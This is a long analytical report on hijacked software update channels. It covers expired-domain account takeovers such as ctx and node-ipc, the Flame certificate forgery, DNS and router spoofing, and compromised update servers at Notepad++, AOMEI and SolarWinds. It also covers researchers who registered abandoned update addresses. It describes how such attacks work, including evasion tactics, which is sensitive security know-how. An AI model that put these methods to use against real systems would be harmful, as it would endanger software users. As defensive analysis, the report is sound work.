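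PyPI removed the ctx package on 24 May and estimated that the malicious versions had been downloaded 27,000 times. The number of affected machines was probably much lower, because most of the increase over the usual 1,600 or so downloads a day came from mirrors that copy new releases automatically. PyPI saw no matching rise in requests from package installers, and only one other PyPI project listed ctx as a dependency.

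The person responsible, who gave the name Aydin and had paid $5 for the domain, described the takeover as research and claimed to have deleted all the data. The Daily Swig's *Security researcher hits back against claims of malicious Python CTX file uploads* (2022) also quotes Somdev Sangwan, a hacker who investigated the takeover and called it "an actual attack". Whatever Aydin intended, the code sent real users' secrets to a server he controlled.

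Aydin also took over phpass, a component for the PHP programming language. *PyPI Library ctx and PHP’s PHPass compromised due to account takeover*, an incident summary from the software foundation CNCF, attributes the two takeovers to an expired email domain and an expired GitHub account.

Criminals have used the email method at the Snap Store, where Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, distributes Linux applications. A former Canonical manager who writes as popey described the attacks in *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains* (2026). At first, the criminals opened new accounts, published a harmless program and replaced it with malware once the store had approved it. Later, they began registering the expired domains of established publishers and resetting the publishers' passwords. They then published updates containing fake cryptocurrency wallets, which asked users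 for their recovery phrase and sent it to the criminals.

Snaps carry cryptographic signatures, but a signature doesn't protect users when malware comes from the publisher's real account. The account's age also helped the criminals, because users tend to trust a publisher with a long history. popey identified two expired domains, storewise.tech and vagueentertainment.com, and thinks there are almost certainly more. He has downloaded and taken apart many of the fake wallets himself. He doesn't have the store's login records, though, and doesn't say how many victims the two takeovers had.

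The node-ipc attack of May 2026 came closer to AI development. Somebody published three malicious versions of this JavaScript component on npm within one minute. They used an account that had permission to publish node-ipc but had never done so, and that had released nothing at all for four years. The account's email address belonged to the domain of a software company that apparently no longer exists. *node-ipc Compromised* (Carta, 2026) reports that somebody registered the domain again on 10 March and set it up to receive mail. The Hacker News (2026) cites another researcher who dates the new registration to 7 May, which is also before the attack.

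Carta calls the email takeover a working hypothesis. He didn't see a password reset, and he acknowledges that the attacker might instead have stolen a login session or compromised the account holder's computer. He also has a commercial interest in the explanation, since his company's monitoring tool had flagged the account 15 days before the attack. Still, the expired domain, the new mail settings and the sudden activity fit his explanation well.

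The malware searched for about 90 kinds of credentials and settings, including those for Claude and for Kiro, a code editor with built-in AI. The attackers evidently expected to find AI tools on developers' machines, though this doesn't show that the malware reached an AI company. Version 12.0.1 stayed inactive unless the name of the program's main file matched a stored hash, which suggests that the attackers were targeting a particular project. The other two versions had no such restriction, according to the security company StepSecurity. All three ran when a program loaded the component, not when the user installed it, so npm's later decision to stop running install scripts by default would not have blocked them.

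An update program that always accepts the newest version can do little about an account takeover. The registry can make takeovers harder by requiring a second login step, or by no longer accepting email addresses on expired domains for password resets, as PyPI now does.

### Why 65,000 domains a day is not a count of hijacks

Attackers have many expired domains to choose from. In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted about 50,400 re-registered domains a day under general endings such as .com. Including country endings such as .de, the figure was about 65,000 a day, or roughly one in five of all new registrations. That rate amounts to nearly 12 million domains in six months.

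Infoblox counts any domain that existed before and reappears with a new creation date, whether or not software still contacts it or anyone has used it to hijack updates. A restaurant's old website counts the same as an update server. Many of the buyers are investors who hope to resell the names. Others are security researchers, including Infoblox's own, who want to keep certain names away from attackers. Infoblox tried to find out how many of the domains go into active use, but ownership and DNS records were often inconclusive.

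The count also misses some names that an attacker could use. A domain that changes hands before deletion, for instance at a registrar's auction, typically keeps its old creation date. Many country registries don't publish creation dates. Abandoned storage buckets and GitHub usernames are left out because they aren't domains.

Infoblox did not measure how many re-registered domains still receive update requests, or how many of the programs sending them would run an unsigned file. Both numbers are needed to estimate how many hijacks are possible. Infoblox's figures do show that someone else can re-register a lapsed update domain without attracting attention. Infoblox itself once missed the renewal emails for one of its internal domains, and the new owner asked for $40,000 to give it back.

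### Hijacks that nobody has found

The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, and some kinds of attack are much easier to notice than others. A package registry offers the same files to everyone, so any user can download a suspicious version and examine it. Volunteers did this with node-ipc on the day of the attack, and one of them alerted npm within the first hour. The ctx attack was discovered after somebody promoted the new version on Reddit and readers saw that the code on GitHub hadn't changed.

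An attacker who owns an update server can send malware to one address and a harmless reply, or none, to everyone else, so an investigator who checks the server later may see nothing wrong. The publisher is no longer watching the domain, and there may be no public copy of what the server sent. Trend Micro began investigating Sogou Zhuyin in June 2025, about seven months after the malicious updates started, after finding malware on one victim's machine. It counted victims from its own monitoring data, so the real number could be much higher.

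Some groups that buy expired domains already hide their malware this way. Infoblox reports that one group, Shady Squirrel, attacks only visitors who arrive by a particular route, often through a search engine, and shows scanners the original page. A second group, Stuffy Squirrel, sends scanners a clean copy of a well-known graphics library. Stuffy Squirrel has operated since at least 2020, and Infoblox knows of no earlier public description of it. Both groups work through websites, but an update server could select its victims in the same way.

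Case reports can therefore prove that a method works and show which checks were missing, but not how common the method is. One documented hijack of an abandoned update server suggests about two in total if investigators find half of them, and about fifty if they find one in fifty. Nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, and the lack of a known case in AI development is only weak evidence that none has happened.

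## Update channels hijacked while still in service

Attackers have also hijacked update channels still in service, whether on the network, at the server or inside the publisher. In most of the network and server cases, the update program didn't check signatures or checked them badly, so the attackers didn't need the publisher's key. Flame, the oldest case here, is the main exception.

### Flame's forged Microsoft certificate

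Flame was a Windows espionage program that security researchers disclosed on 28 May 2012. It could use an infected machine to intercept update requests from other machines on the same local network and send them malware disguised as a Windows update. Security researchers had long feared this kind of attack, according to Lemos in *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*. Windows Update checks signatures, so the attackers needed a certificate that Windows would accept as Microsoft's.

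The attackers behind the Flame malware got a certificate for signing code as Microsoft through a licensing service for Terminal Server, a Microsoft product for remote work. The service issued customers certificates that led back to a root certificate Windows trusted for Microsoft's own software. On versions of Windows older than Vista, a customer could use such a certificate to sign code that appeared to come from Microsoft. Vista and later versions rejected these certificates because they contained a licensing field, marked "critical", that Windows didn't recognise. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how the attackers removed that field.

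They relied on a weakness in MD5, an old hash function. A certificate authority signs the hash of a certificate, not the certificate itself. Suppose Microsoft signs a certificate *c*, and the attackers have prepared a forgery *c*′ such that

MD5(*c*′) = MD5(*c*).

Microsoft's signature on *c* is then also valid for *c*′. To build such a pair, the attackers had to predict exactly what Microsoft would write into *c*, including its serial number. The licensing service numbered its certificates predictably, so a few trial requests could reveal the likely next number. In the forgery, the attackers put the unwanted licensing field inside an obsolete field that Microsoft's software didn't use.

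Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, examined the forgery with a tool he had written to detect such collisions. According to CWI (2012), the attackers had used an unknown variant of a method he had helped develop, and he judged that designing it required world-class cryptanalysis. They apparently forged the certificate in February 2010, a year after Microsoft and several governments had barred certificate authorities from using MD5 signatures, but Microsoft had overlooked its own licensing service. Stevens also notes that his group had published working code for its version of the method in June 2009, so a less skilled attacker could have forged a certificate too.

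Reavey (2012) explains in *Security Advisory 2718704* that an attacker had to both use the certificate and intercept the victim's traffic to imitate Windows Update. Microsoft revoked the licensing service's past and present certificates. It put the service's new certificates under a separate root that Windows doesn't trust, and stopped issuing ones that can sign code.

Flame showed that a signature check can work as designed and still accept malware, because Windows accepted too many certificates as Microsoft's. An update program is safer if it accepts only updates signed with a key reserved for that purpose.

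### False answers on the network

Later groups avoided having to break the cryptography by choosing programs that didn't check signatures properly. In mid-2023, the security company Volexity investigated infections at several organisations and linked them to StormBamboo, a Chinese-speaking espionage group. In one case, false DNS answers came from the victim's internet provider, although Volexity had first suspected that the attackers had broken into the victim's firewall. The false answers stopped immediately when the provider restarted some equipment and took other parts offline, but nobody could tell which device had produced them.

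The targeted programs requested their manifests over unencrypted connections. One of them, the media player 5KPlayer, checks for a new version of its YoutubeDL component every time it starts. The attackers sent it a manifest listing a new version, then a package with malicious code in the middle of one file. That code downloaded Mac or Windows malware, depending on the victim's computer. On one Mac, the attackers also installed a Chrome extension that copied browser cookies to a Google Drive account. Such cookies can keep a person logged in to websites.

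Volexity's case helped explain an earlier one. In April 2023, the security company ESET reported that an international NGO in China had received malicious updates. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers compromised an ISP to deliver malicious software updates* recounts that ESET couldn't tell whether the attackers had compromised the publisher or the network. The two look much the same on the victim's machine. Volexity's case also shows that an organisation can secure its own network and still receive false updates through its internet provider.

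In April 2025, ESET described a group it calls TheWizards, which works from a machine it has already compromised inside the victim's network. Its tool, Spellbinder, announces five times a second that this machine is a router for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Windows machines with IPv6 enabled accept the announcement and send it their traffic. Spellbinder then falsely answers lookups for a fixed list of domains, many of which belong to large Chinese software companies such as Tencent and Baidu.

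In a 2024 attack, Tencent's messaging program QQ requested an update and received a manifest with a download address, an MD5 hash and an empty signature field. QQ downloaded and installed the file. An attacker can use other machines' updaters in this way to spread from a single infected computer, without compromising the publisher or the internet provider. The targets of the group behind the attack include individuals and gambling companies in the Philippines, Cambodia, the United Arab Emirates, mainland China and Hong Kong.

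PlushDaemon, another China-aligned group, compromises routers, probably through software flaws or default passwords. ESET reported in November 2025 that the group then installs a program that forwards every DNS query to a server it controls. If a query concerns software updates, the server returns the address of a machine that delivers malware. ESET studied how the group hijacks updates for Sogou Pinyin, a typing program separate from the discontinued Sogou Zhuyin, but the group does the same to many other popular Chinese programs. Since 2019, ESET has seen victims in six countries and territories, including a university in Beijing and a Japanese manufacturer's branch in Cambodia.

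Either an encrypted connection or a proper signature check would have blocked most of these attacks.

### Notepad++

Attackers hijacked updates for the text editor Notepad++ by breaking into the company that hosted its update server. The editor's maintainer, Don Ho, published a detailed account on 2 February 2026. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces it with a letter from the hosting company.

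The intrusion began in June 2025 on a server that Notepad++ shared with other customers. On 2 September, the hosting provider updated the server's kernel and firmware during routine maintenance, and the intruders apparently lost access. But they still had credentials for the provider's internal services, which let them continue to redirect update requests until 2 December, when the provider finished changing the credentials and repairing the flaws. The intruders later tried to exploit one of the repaired flaws again and failed, according to the provider's logs.

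The attackers redirected update requests from selected Notepad++ users to their own server, which returned a false manifest. Other users received the genuine one. The hosting provider found no sign that the intruders had attacked any other customer on the server, and thinks they may have known that Notepad++ verified its updates poorly. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from Western Australia's government security centre, relays an attribution of the attack to Lotus Blossom, a Chinese espionage group.

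The accounts disagree about when the attack ended. Ampcus Cyber's *When Updates Become Weapons* dates the malicious updates to between late July and late October. The experts who worked with Ho thought the attack had stopped on 10 November, but according to the host's letter, the attackers may have had access until 2 December. Ho chose the widest period, June to 2 December, which is the sensible choice for an organisation that wants to search its old logs. Ho doesn't say how many users received malware.

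He repaired the update program in stages:

- Version 8.8.7 introduced a code signature from GlobalSign, a commercial certificate authority. Users no longer had to install the project's own root certificate.
- Version 8.8.9, released on 9 December 2025, checks the signature and certificate of each downloaded installer and cancels the update if either check fails.
- The update server now signs its manifest as well. Ho announced that version 8.9.2 would make the certificate and signature checks mandatory.

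The check in 8.8.9 would have stopped this attack unless the intruders could also get their installer signed. A signed manifest also prevents an intruder on the server from changing the version number or the download address. Ho's account doesn't mention an expiry date, though, so a freeze attack may still be possible.

Ho asked users to download version 8.9.1 themselves and run its installer. Copies older than 8.8.9 would otherwise rely on their weak updater to fetch the fix.

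### AOMEI Backupper

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, intruders repeatedly altered files on the company's update servers and restored the originals five to ten minutes later. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) says its investigators had never seen such short windows in an attack of this kind.

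The attackers used the channel through which AOMEI sends promotional pop-ups. Santharam, Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, explain that two small configuration files control it. One gives the program the download address and expected MD5 hash of a package of pop-up material. The other specifies what a companion program should display. During the attack, the first file pointed to the attackers' package, and the second made the companion program open a web page from that package in a 1×1-pixel window. The page then started the malware.

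Backupper fetched both files over an encrypted connection but didn't check who had written them. The mistake resembles the one in Sogou Zhuyin's updater, except that the server still belonged to AOMEI. A security review therefore has to cover every channel that can bring executable files onto a machine, including one meant for advertising.

Santharam and his colleagues work for ManageEngine, whose monitoring software detected the attack. On 28 May, the software recorded Backupper installing a remote-control tool at two unrelated organisations in different countries. One of them contacted ManageEngine about it on 7 June. By then the program that installed the tool had deleted itself, and VirusTotal, a large public collection of suspicious files, had no record of the program's hash. The researchers reconstructed the attack from records of which program had started which.

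ManageEngine says that it warned AOMEI in June and that AOMEI first blamed someone intercepting updates in transit. The attackers struck at least twice more. Martin and Greig (2026) report in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* that AOMEI found traces of the intrusion only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of the tampering in July. AOMEI told them on 20 October that it had not yet identified or notified infected customers. It says it has since found no malicious files on the server, but ManageEngine hasn't independently confirmed that the attackers lost access.

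### Malware from the publisher's own systems

In 2017, attackers hid a backdoor in updates of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. On 27 June they used it to release NotPetya, malware that made infected computers unusable and spread to companies around the world. The backdoor was in a module that also contained M.E.Doc's normal code, which suggests that the attackers had access to the source code. Signature checks offer little protection when the publisher itself releases the altered code.

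The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is the standard example of malware with a valid signature. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders placed malware on its build server that replaced a source file while Orion was compiling, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. About 18,000 customers received the update. The attackers, whom Vanderlee and Carrera identify as a Russian espionage group, then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US government agencies. Even if all of these were Orion customers, they made up only about 0.6% of those who received the update.

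A similar attack in 2026 affected DAEMON Tools, a Windows program for opening disk images. From 8 April, its official website distributed malicious installers with the developer's valid signature, according to The Hacker News (2026). Neowin's *DAEMON TOOLS supply chain attack ongoing since April, thousands affected* (2026) reports that the developer confirmed somebody had interfered with its build environment. The security company Kaspersky saw several thousand infection attempts in more than 100 countries. Only about a dozen machines, in retail, scientific, government and manufacturing organisations, received further malware.

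### The cases compared

| Case | Point of attack | Duration | Exposed, and chosen for further attack | Check that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flame | Local network, with a forged certificate | Forgery in February 2010; discovery in May 2012 | No count of infections through updates | A key reserved for updates, without MD5 |
| StormBamboo | Internet provider's DNS | Incidents in mid-2023 | Several organisations; no total | Signature on the downloaded file |
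| TheWizards | Local network | 2022 to at least 2024 | Users on networks the group had entered; no total | Signature on the downloaded file |
| PlushDaemon | Routers | 2019 to 2025 | Users behind hacked routers; victims in six countries and territories | Signature on the downloaded file |
| Notepad++ | Hosting company | June to December 2025, at the widest estimate | Users who checked for updates; only selected users received malware | Signature on the installer |
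| AOMEI Backupper | Publisher's update server | April to July 2026, for minutes at a time | Any copy that checked during a window; victims in 11 countries, no total | Signatures on both configuration files |
| M.E.Doc | Publisher's software | April to June 2017 | Users of the altered versions; NotPetya then spread indiscriminately | None in the update program |
| SolarWinds | Build server | Updates from March 2020; discovery in December | About 18,000 customers; roughly 100 companies and nine agencies | None in the update program; an independent rebuild might have exposed it |
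| DAEMON Tools | Build environment | 8 April to early May 2026 | Several thousand infection attempts; about a dozen machines | None in the update program |

The victim counts aren't comparable because SolarWinds could estimate how many customers had received its update, while ESET and Google report only what their own monitoring detected.

### Why so few people notice

Most of these attackers limited who received malware or what it did next. CATCHDNS, a tool that Volexity found on a firewall in another investigation, lets its operator restrict false web replies to one internet address and set a maximum number of them. Once it reaches that maximum, the tool stops interfering with matching requests.

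AOMEI's attackers didn't choose their victims individually. Anyone who checked at the right moment received the malware, but those moments were rare. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed windows, of ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. Suppose that each copy of Backupper checks once a day at a random time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance that a given copy checks during at least one window is about

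(10 + 6 + 5) / 1,440 ≈ 1.5%.

If 100,000 copies were active, the attackers would reach about 1,500 machines, or 1.5%, in 21 minutes. A researcher who inspects the server once a day has the same 1.5% chance of seeing a problem. Hourly inspections would raise that chance to about 31%, and inspections every five minutes should catch all three windows. These rates are illustrative, since the real interval between Backupper's checks may differ. Google thinks there were probably more windows that it didn't see.

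Frequent inspection wouldn't have caught the Notepad++ attack, because the attackers chose which users received the false manifest. Victims' machines hold better evidence. ManageEngine could reconstruct the AOMEI attack because its software had recorded, at two customers, an unsigned program starting from a folder meant for web pages. An organisation that saw only one such event might have blamed something on its own network, as Volexity first blamed the firewall.

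In the SolarWinds attack, everyone who received the malicious file, which had a valid signature, could have examined it. But the attackers did nothing further on most machines, so recipients had little reason to look. The security company FireEye discovered the malware in December 2020, about nine months after the first malicious updates, while investigating a breach of its own network.

### Which of these programs developers use

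Notepad++ is the clearest example of a programmer's tool. Developers also use the text editor EmEditor. Trend Micro found a malicious EmEditor installer that steals credentials and can help an attacker move to other machines on the network, though this was a compromised download, not a hijacked updater. QQ and Sogou Pinyin are everyday programs in China, so many developers there have them. Orion's users are mainly network administrators, and M.E.Doc's were accountants.

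Backupper and DAEMON Tools are general Windows programs, so the risk from a hijacked update depends on the machine they run on. ManageEngine's researchers told Martin and Greig that a backup program has access to every file and contacts its publisher on a schedule, so its traffic looks normal. On an AI developer's computer, those files could include source code and the access keys for a training cluster.

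The clusters mostly run Linux, where these Windows programs aren't used. To reach one through Notepad++ or Backupper, an attacker would probably have to steal credentials from a developer's desktop first, whereas a malicious package such as the backdoored LiteLLM release can run directly in the environment that installs it. Published descriptions of victims mention universities and scientific organisations but no AI developer.

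## Researchers who registered abandoned update addresses

To find out how many machines would contact an attacker, several groups of researchers have registered abandoned addresses that installed software still contacts and recorded who requested what. The attackers behind the Sogou Zhuyin hijack also began by registering an abandoned address, but they responded to the requests with malware.

Finding an abandoned update address takes more work than registering it. Researchers may watch the traffic of a phone or laptop, read the settings file of an installed program, or search public code and documentation for dead links. Registration costs a few dollars or less. Each entry in the log of the researchers' server normally includes the sender's internet address, the requested file and the user agent, which is a line of text with the name and version of the requesting program. Some update programs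 also send an identifier for the machine.

### Ragentek's phone updater

In 2016, researchers from the security companies BitSight and AnubisNetworks bought a cheap Android phone, a BLU Studio G, and recorded its traffic. Dahlberg describes in *Ragentek Android OTA Update Mechanism Vulnerable To MITM Attack* how the phone contacted a server belonging to the Chinese software company Ragentek soon after its first start. It then tried two other domains from a built-in list. Nobody owned either, so AnubisNetworks registered both.

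The requests came from an update program with full rights over the phone. CERT Coordination Center's *Ragentek Android OTA update mechanism vulnerable to MITM attack* (2016) explains that the program used no encryption and didn't check what it downloaded. A server could reply with a new app, new settings or any command for the phone to run. Somebody had also altered the phone's software to hide the program from lists of running processes, and Dahlberg found no clear reason for this.

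More than 2.8 million devices of about 55 models contacted the two domains. Each check-in included the phone's number and its IMEI, a serial number for mobile phones, so the researchers could tell phones apart much better than by internet address. They could not have counted phones by counting requests, because a phone that got no answer tried again after ten minutes and could send as many as 144 requests a day.

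To find out what a reply could do, the researchers imitated Ragentek's server on a test network. They used it to make their own phone create an empty file in a folder that ordinary apps can't write to. They sent no commands to anyone else's phone. An attacker who had registered the two domains first could have sent commands to nearly 3 million phones. BLU released a fix, but the CERT Coordination Center had received no statement from any of the manufacturers when it published its list of 19 affected models.

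### About 150 abandoned storage buckets

The security company watchTowr looked for abandoned Amazon storage buckets instead of domains. Its researchers registered about 150 of the buckets for just over $400 and received more than 8 million requests in two months, according to *8 Million Requests Later* (February 2025).

Their software searched places such as source code, build tools, mobile apps and installation instructions for references to missing buckets. They kept to names that seemed to have belonged to governments, large companies, technology and security firms, or major open-source projects, and entered the interesting ones into Amazon's ordinary registration form. Because they chose names likely to have many users, the average abandoned bucket probably gets far fewer requests than their average of about 53,000.

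An attacker could have exploited only some of these requests. An antivirus company had once used one of the buckets to distribute its Linux software, and installed copies still contacted it through the package managers apt and yum. Both package managers check signatures, so a new owner of the bucket could not have made them install malware. watchTowr treats these requests as a sign of the antivirus company's carelessness, not as a usable vulnerability.

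Many Mac applications contacted the buckets through Sparkle. Requests for GitUp, a tool for managing source code, came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, and requests for Houseparty, a social network that closed in 2021, came from almost 3,000. Sparkle installs a new version only if the same developer signed both it and the installed version. But by default it doesn't require a signature on the manifest, which controls the release notes that users see. An attacker could therefore use the release notes to tell users to download the new version by hand, and link to malware.

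watchTowr says that attackers have already used this trick, and quotes a victim who downloaded an infected copy of the video converter HandBrake. A notice in the update window had told him to fetch a whole new copy, and he thinks he clicked past a warning from the Mac about unsigned software. But in his account the malware came from a compromised download mirror, and nothing in it suggests that anyone had forged the notice. His story shows that a developer will follow such a notice. It's weaker evidence that attackers have written one.

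Other requests were for files that nothing would have checked. People were still downloading GitUp and Houseparty from the buckets with web browsers, which bypasses Sparkle's signature check. At one point, the GitUp recipe in Homebrew, a Mac package manager, also pointed to GitUp's bucket, with the hash check switched off. A public script for BOSH, a system that manages virtual machines, downloaded a program from another bucket and, without verifying it, packed it into software meant for every machine that BOSH managed.

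Build servers sent more than a million requests for small files that list the components a program needs. Many went to a bucket that had apparently been the official source of Fabric, a discontinued tool for reporting app crashes. An attacker who changed such a file could have added malicious code to whatever the server was building, and the server's owner might then have passed it on to customers. The researchers concede that a build tool could check signatures on these files, but think it very unlikely that any did.

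The most sensitive requests came from a maker of VPN appliances, devices that let staff connect to a company's network from outside. New appliances apparently requested their basic configuration file, including keys and network routes, from one bucket. Whoever wrote that file would have controlled the appliance. The log also contained usernames of the manufacturer's employees, who were trying to set up cloud systems from templates that no longer existed.

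### Requests for an Anaconda installer

The study's finding closest to AI development involves Anaconda, which distributes Python and many packages for data science and machine learning. watchTowr received many requests for a Linux installer script connected with Anaconda, named ae5-conda-latest-Linux-x86_64.sh.

The requests went to a storage bucket named airgap.svc.anaconda.com. The name looks like an address on Anaconda's own website, but any Amazon customer could have registered it. The researchers found the bucket's address in documentation for what seemed to be an Anaconda-related add-on to Visual Studio Code. The documentation told users to install software from the bucket. The address had also spread to other websites, which listed it as an official source.

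The researchers couldn't tell whether Anaconda had ever owned the bucket. The documentation's author may have meant the ordinary web address and added Amazon's storage ending by mistake. If Anaconda once owned the bucket, it could have prevented the problem by keeping it. If the address was a mistake from the start, someone would have had to notice the error in the documentation.

The user downloads and runs the script directly, so no update program checks a signature. An attacker who controlled the bucket could have run commands on the machine of anyone who followed the instructions. But watchTowr doesn't say how many of these requests it received or whose machines sent them. The requests show that some people or automated tools were looking for AI-related software at an address that an attacker could have bought, but not that any AI company was among them.

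The researchers also weren't searching for AI tools, and they admit that they had trouble working out what Anaconda does, beyond "Something about AI." They looked only at storage buckets, not at account names on model hubs. The one such case they describe is therefore weak evidence of how many exist.

### Dragon Boss Solutions

In March 2026, the security company Huntress investigated adware signed by the company Dragon Boss Solutions. The adware's update program was installing a script that removed antivirus software and stopped users from reinstalling it. Huntress' *When PUPs Grow Fangs* describes finding the update addresses in the program's settings file. On one computer, an unregistered domain was only the fallback address, but on another, the main address, chromsterabrowser.com, was unregistered.

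The researchers first tested the update program in a laboratory. They redirected its requests to their own server and sent it an unsigned package that opened the Windows calculator. The program installed the package with full rights and without asking the user. Over an encrypted connection, it required a certificate from a recognised authority, and the package also had to be the expected size. The domain's new owner could easily have met both conditions.

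Huntress then registered both domains and recorded requests for 24 hours. They came from 23,565 internet addresses in 124 countries, more than half of them in the United States. The article's title gives the figure as more than 25,000 endpoints, which doesn't match its own log. The article also lists 324 infections in "high-value" networks, 221 of them at universities and colleges. A university's address could belong to a research server or to a student's laptop on the campus network.

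### Time4Popcorn and the trouble with counting

Eye Security found Time4Popcorn's abandoned updater on a client's laptop, where it kept trying to reach a domain that nobody owned. The company registered the domain and immediately received about 50 requests a second, The Hacker News reports. At that rate, about 4.3 million a day, one abandoned film-streaming program could produce more requests in two days than watchTowr received at about 150 buckets in two months. The number of requests depends mostly on how often each copy of a program contacts the server.

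The updater also sent a hardware ID, and Eye Security recorded more than 3.8 million IDs over six months. It then discovered that some Windows computers shared an ID, which made the count too low, and that the IDs of some Macs changed, which made it too high. The company's revised estimate is 2.5 to 3 million Windows computers and 250,000 to 350,000 Macs, or roughly 3 million machines in all.

Counting machines by internet address causes similar errors. A whole office can share one address, and a laptop can use several in a day as it moves between networks. A short observation period reduces repeat counting of laptops but misses machines that are switched off.

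| Experiment | Names registered | What the researchers counted | How the count can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ragentek | 2 domains | Over 2.8 million devices | A running total can include phones no longer in use |
| watchTowr | About 150 buckets | Over 8 million requests in two months | One machine can send thousands |
| Dragon Boss | 2 domains | 23,565 internet addresses in 24 hours | Machines can share an address or change theirs |
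| Time4Popcorn | 15 domains | Over 3.8 million hardware IDs in six months | Machines can share an ID or change theirs |

From November 2025, Eye Security used the domains to send out its own update. According to Antipov (2026), in *Мёртвый Popcorn Time едва не воскрес ботнетом на миллионах компьютеров*, this update stopped the updater on Windows and Mac computers and prevented it from starting again. The Android version, however, asks the user before installing anything, according to Teusink (2026) in *CVE-2026-30612*, Eye Security's advisory.

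By the time the company stopped in March 2026, machines had downloaded the update more than 2 million times. Some reports counted each download as a separate computer. Arghire (2026), for example, says in *Dead Popcorn Time Updater Put Millions of Computers at Risk of Takeover* that researchers disabled the updater on 2 million systems. The true number may be lower, because if an antivirus program deleted the update before it ran, the updater would have stayed active and could have downloaded the update again.

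The number of requests also isn't proportional to the number of machines. By December 2025, Eye Security had updated more than 1 million of an estimated 3 million systems, perhaps a little over a third, but requests had fallen by about 90%. Computers in daily use probably sent most of the requests, while many of the 3 million were rarely switched on or had gone out of use during the six months. An attacker who held the domain for a day would have reached fewer machines than the headline figure.

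### Changing strangers' computers

Eye Security was the only one of the four groups to change strangers' computers. Its main justification was that nobody else would repair them. The publisher was gone, the updater accepted files from anyone, and a criminal who registered any of the lapsed domains could have taken control of a great many machines. The company took legal advice before sending its update, which did as little as possible and neither deleted files nor collected data.

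InternetUA's *Дослідники вимкнули Time4Popcorn через ризик створення ботнету* (2026), which relays a report from The Verge, adds that Eye Security acknowledged the ethical questions but called inaction the only alternative. But the company could also have kept the domains as a sinkhole and sent nothing, as the other three groups did. A sinkhole would have protected users less well, because an attacker on the network could still have answered the updater's unencrypted requests. Antipov also reports that some of the update domains had already passed to other owners. A sinkhole must also be paid for as long as old copies remain in use.

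The main objection to Eye Security's operation is that the owners of the computers hadn't agreed to it. Eye Security compared it with one in 2021, when Dutch police sent an update that disabled the Emotet malware on infected computers, but the police have public authority that a private company lacks. People who install a program with automatic updates agree to receive them from its publisher. If that consent also covered whoever bought the domain, it would cover a criminal who bought it.

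The law is uncertain for a similar reason. Laws against computer intrusion generally depend on whether the owner gave permission. Legal advice can reduce the company's own risk, but neither it nor good intentions can replace that permission. The affected machines were in many countries, and some were on government and military networks.

The update also raised practical objections. Nobody could test it on every kind of machine that would run it, and a mistake in a program with full rights can do serious damage. After somebody uploaded the update to VirusTotal, antivirus products began to flag it as malware, and Eye Security reworked it until only one product still flagged it. This was sensible, because any product that blocked the update left the dangerous updater running, but malware authors also rework their files to avoid detection. An administrator who found an unknown program disabling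 a Windows service would have had good reason to suspect an attack.

Disabling the updater also didn't make the rest of the program safe. Antipov notes that Time4Popcorn contains a browser engine from 2014 with its main protection switched off, and that it still contacts other abandoned domains. The researchers showed that a script could start another program through Time4Popcorn. Teusink recommends uninstalling it, but users who saw no warning had no reason to do so.

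On balance, the intervention seems defensible for an abandoned entertainment program whose updater no longer had a use. It would be much harder to defend on a build server or a hospital computer, where stopping the wrong service could interrupt important work.

Recording requests without replying raises milder problems of the same kind. The Ragentek phones sent their owners' numbers to AnubisNetworks, although AnubisNetworks had not requested them. In an earlier study, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues took control of Torpig, a network of infected computers, for ten days. They observed more than 180,000 infections and recorded almost 70 GB of data that the malware had collected. Torpig was built to steal bank and credit card details, so the researchers inevitably received private information about its victims.

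Researchers also have to dispose of the names safely. If they publish a name and then let its registration lapse, attackers will know which name to register. watchTowr transferred almost all of its buckets to Amazon, which made them unavailable to others, and returned a few to the VPN manufacturer. It was reluctant to return buckets to other former owners because it couldn't easily verify who they were. Eye Security gave its 15 domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, which now runs most of the old update addresses as a sinkhole.

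### From a request to a successful attack

A log entry proves that a machine requested a file from an abandoned address, but not that it would have run the file. The user agent helps to identify the requesting program, but a sender can put any text there, and even an accurate one can be ambiguous. watchTowr describes a request for a virtual machine image made through Vagrant, a tool for creating virtual machines, and concludes that somebody was building a machine from the image. But the user agent contained the words "Vagrant Cloud box verifier", so the request may have been an automated check that the link still worked.

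AnubisNetworks and Huntress both showed in laboratory tests that an update program would accept a file from the address's new owner. The machines they counted were therefore very probably open to attack, provided that the copies in use behaved like the tested ones. The bucket study's finding that an attacker could have taken over hundreds of build servers is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from the type of file and didn't send a modified file to a test server.

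Eye Security has the strongest evidence because strangers' computers ran its file, and the requests then nearly stopped. An attacker could have run malware on many of those computers, although antivirus programs might have blocked some of it, as they blocked the first version of Eye Security's file.

Establishing who owns a machine is harder. Looking up an internet address usually gives the organisation that runs the network, and providers often reassign addresses. A machine's DNS name is sometimes more informative. watchTowr used such names to identify what appeared to be a large payment company's card-processing servers, which were downloading an unsigned program. It had no comparable detail about the machines that requested the Anaconda installer.

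The log also begins only when the researchers register the name. One of the buckets had held installers for Emscripten, a tool that converts programs to run in web browsers. The project removed the address from its documentation in March 2015, but requests were still arriving more than nine years later. In the meantime, somebody else could have registered the bucket, used it to send out malware and then deleted the bucket, and the later requests would look the same as if nobody had.

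## Abandoned names in package registries, model hubs and datasets

The takeover experiments measured traffic at a few addresses that researchers had picked as promising. Other researchers have checked long lists, such as all the publishers in a package registry, for names that their owners have abandoned. This shows what share of the names is abandoned, which the experiments couldn't show. It usually doesn't show how many people still use those names, so the registry with the highest share isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

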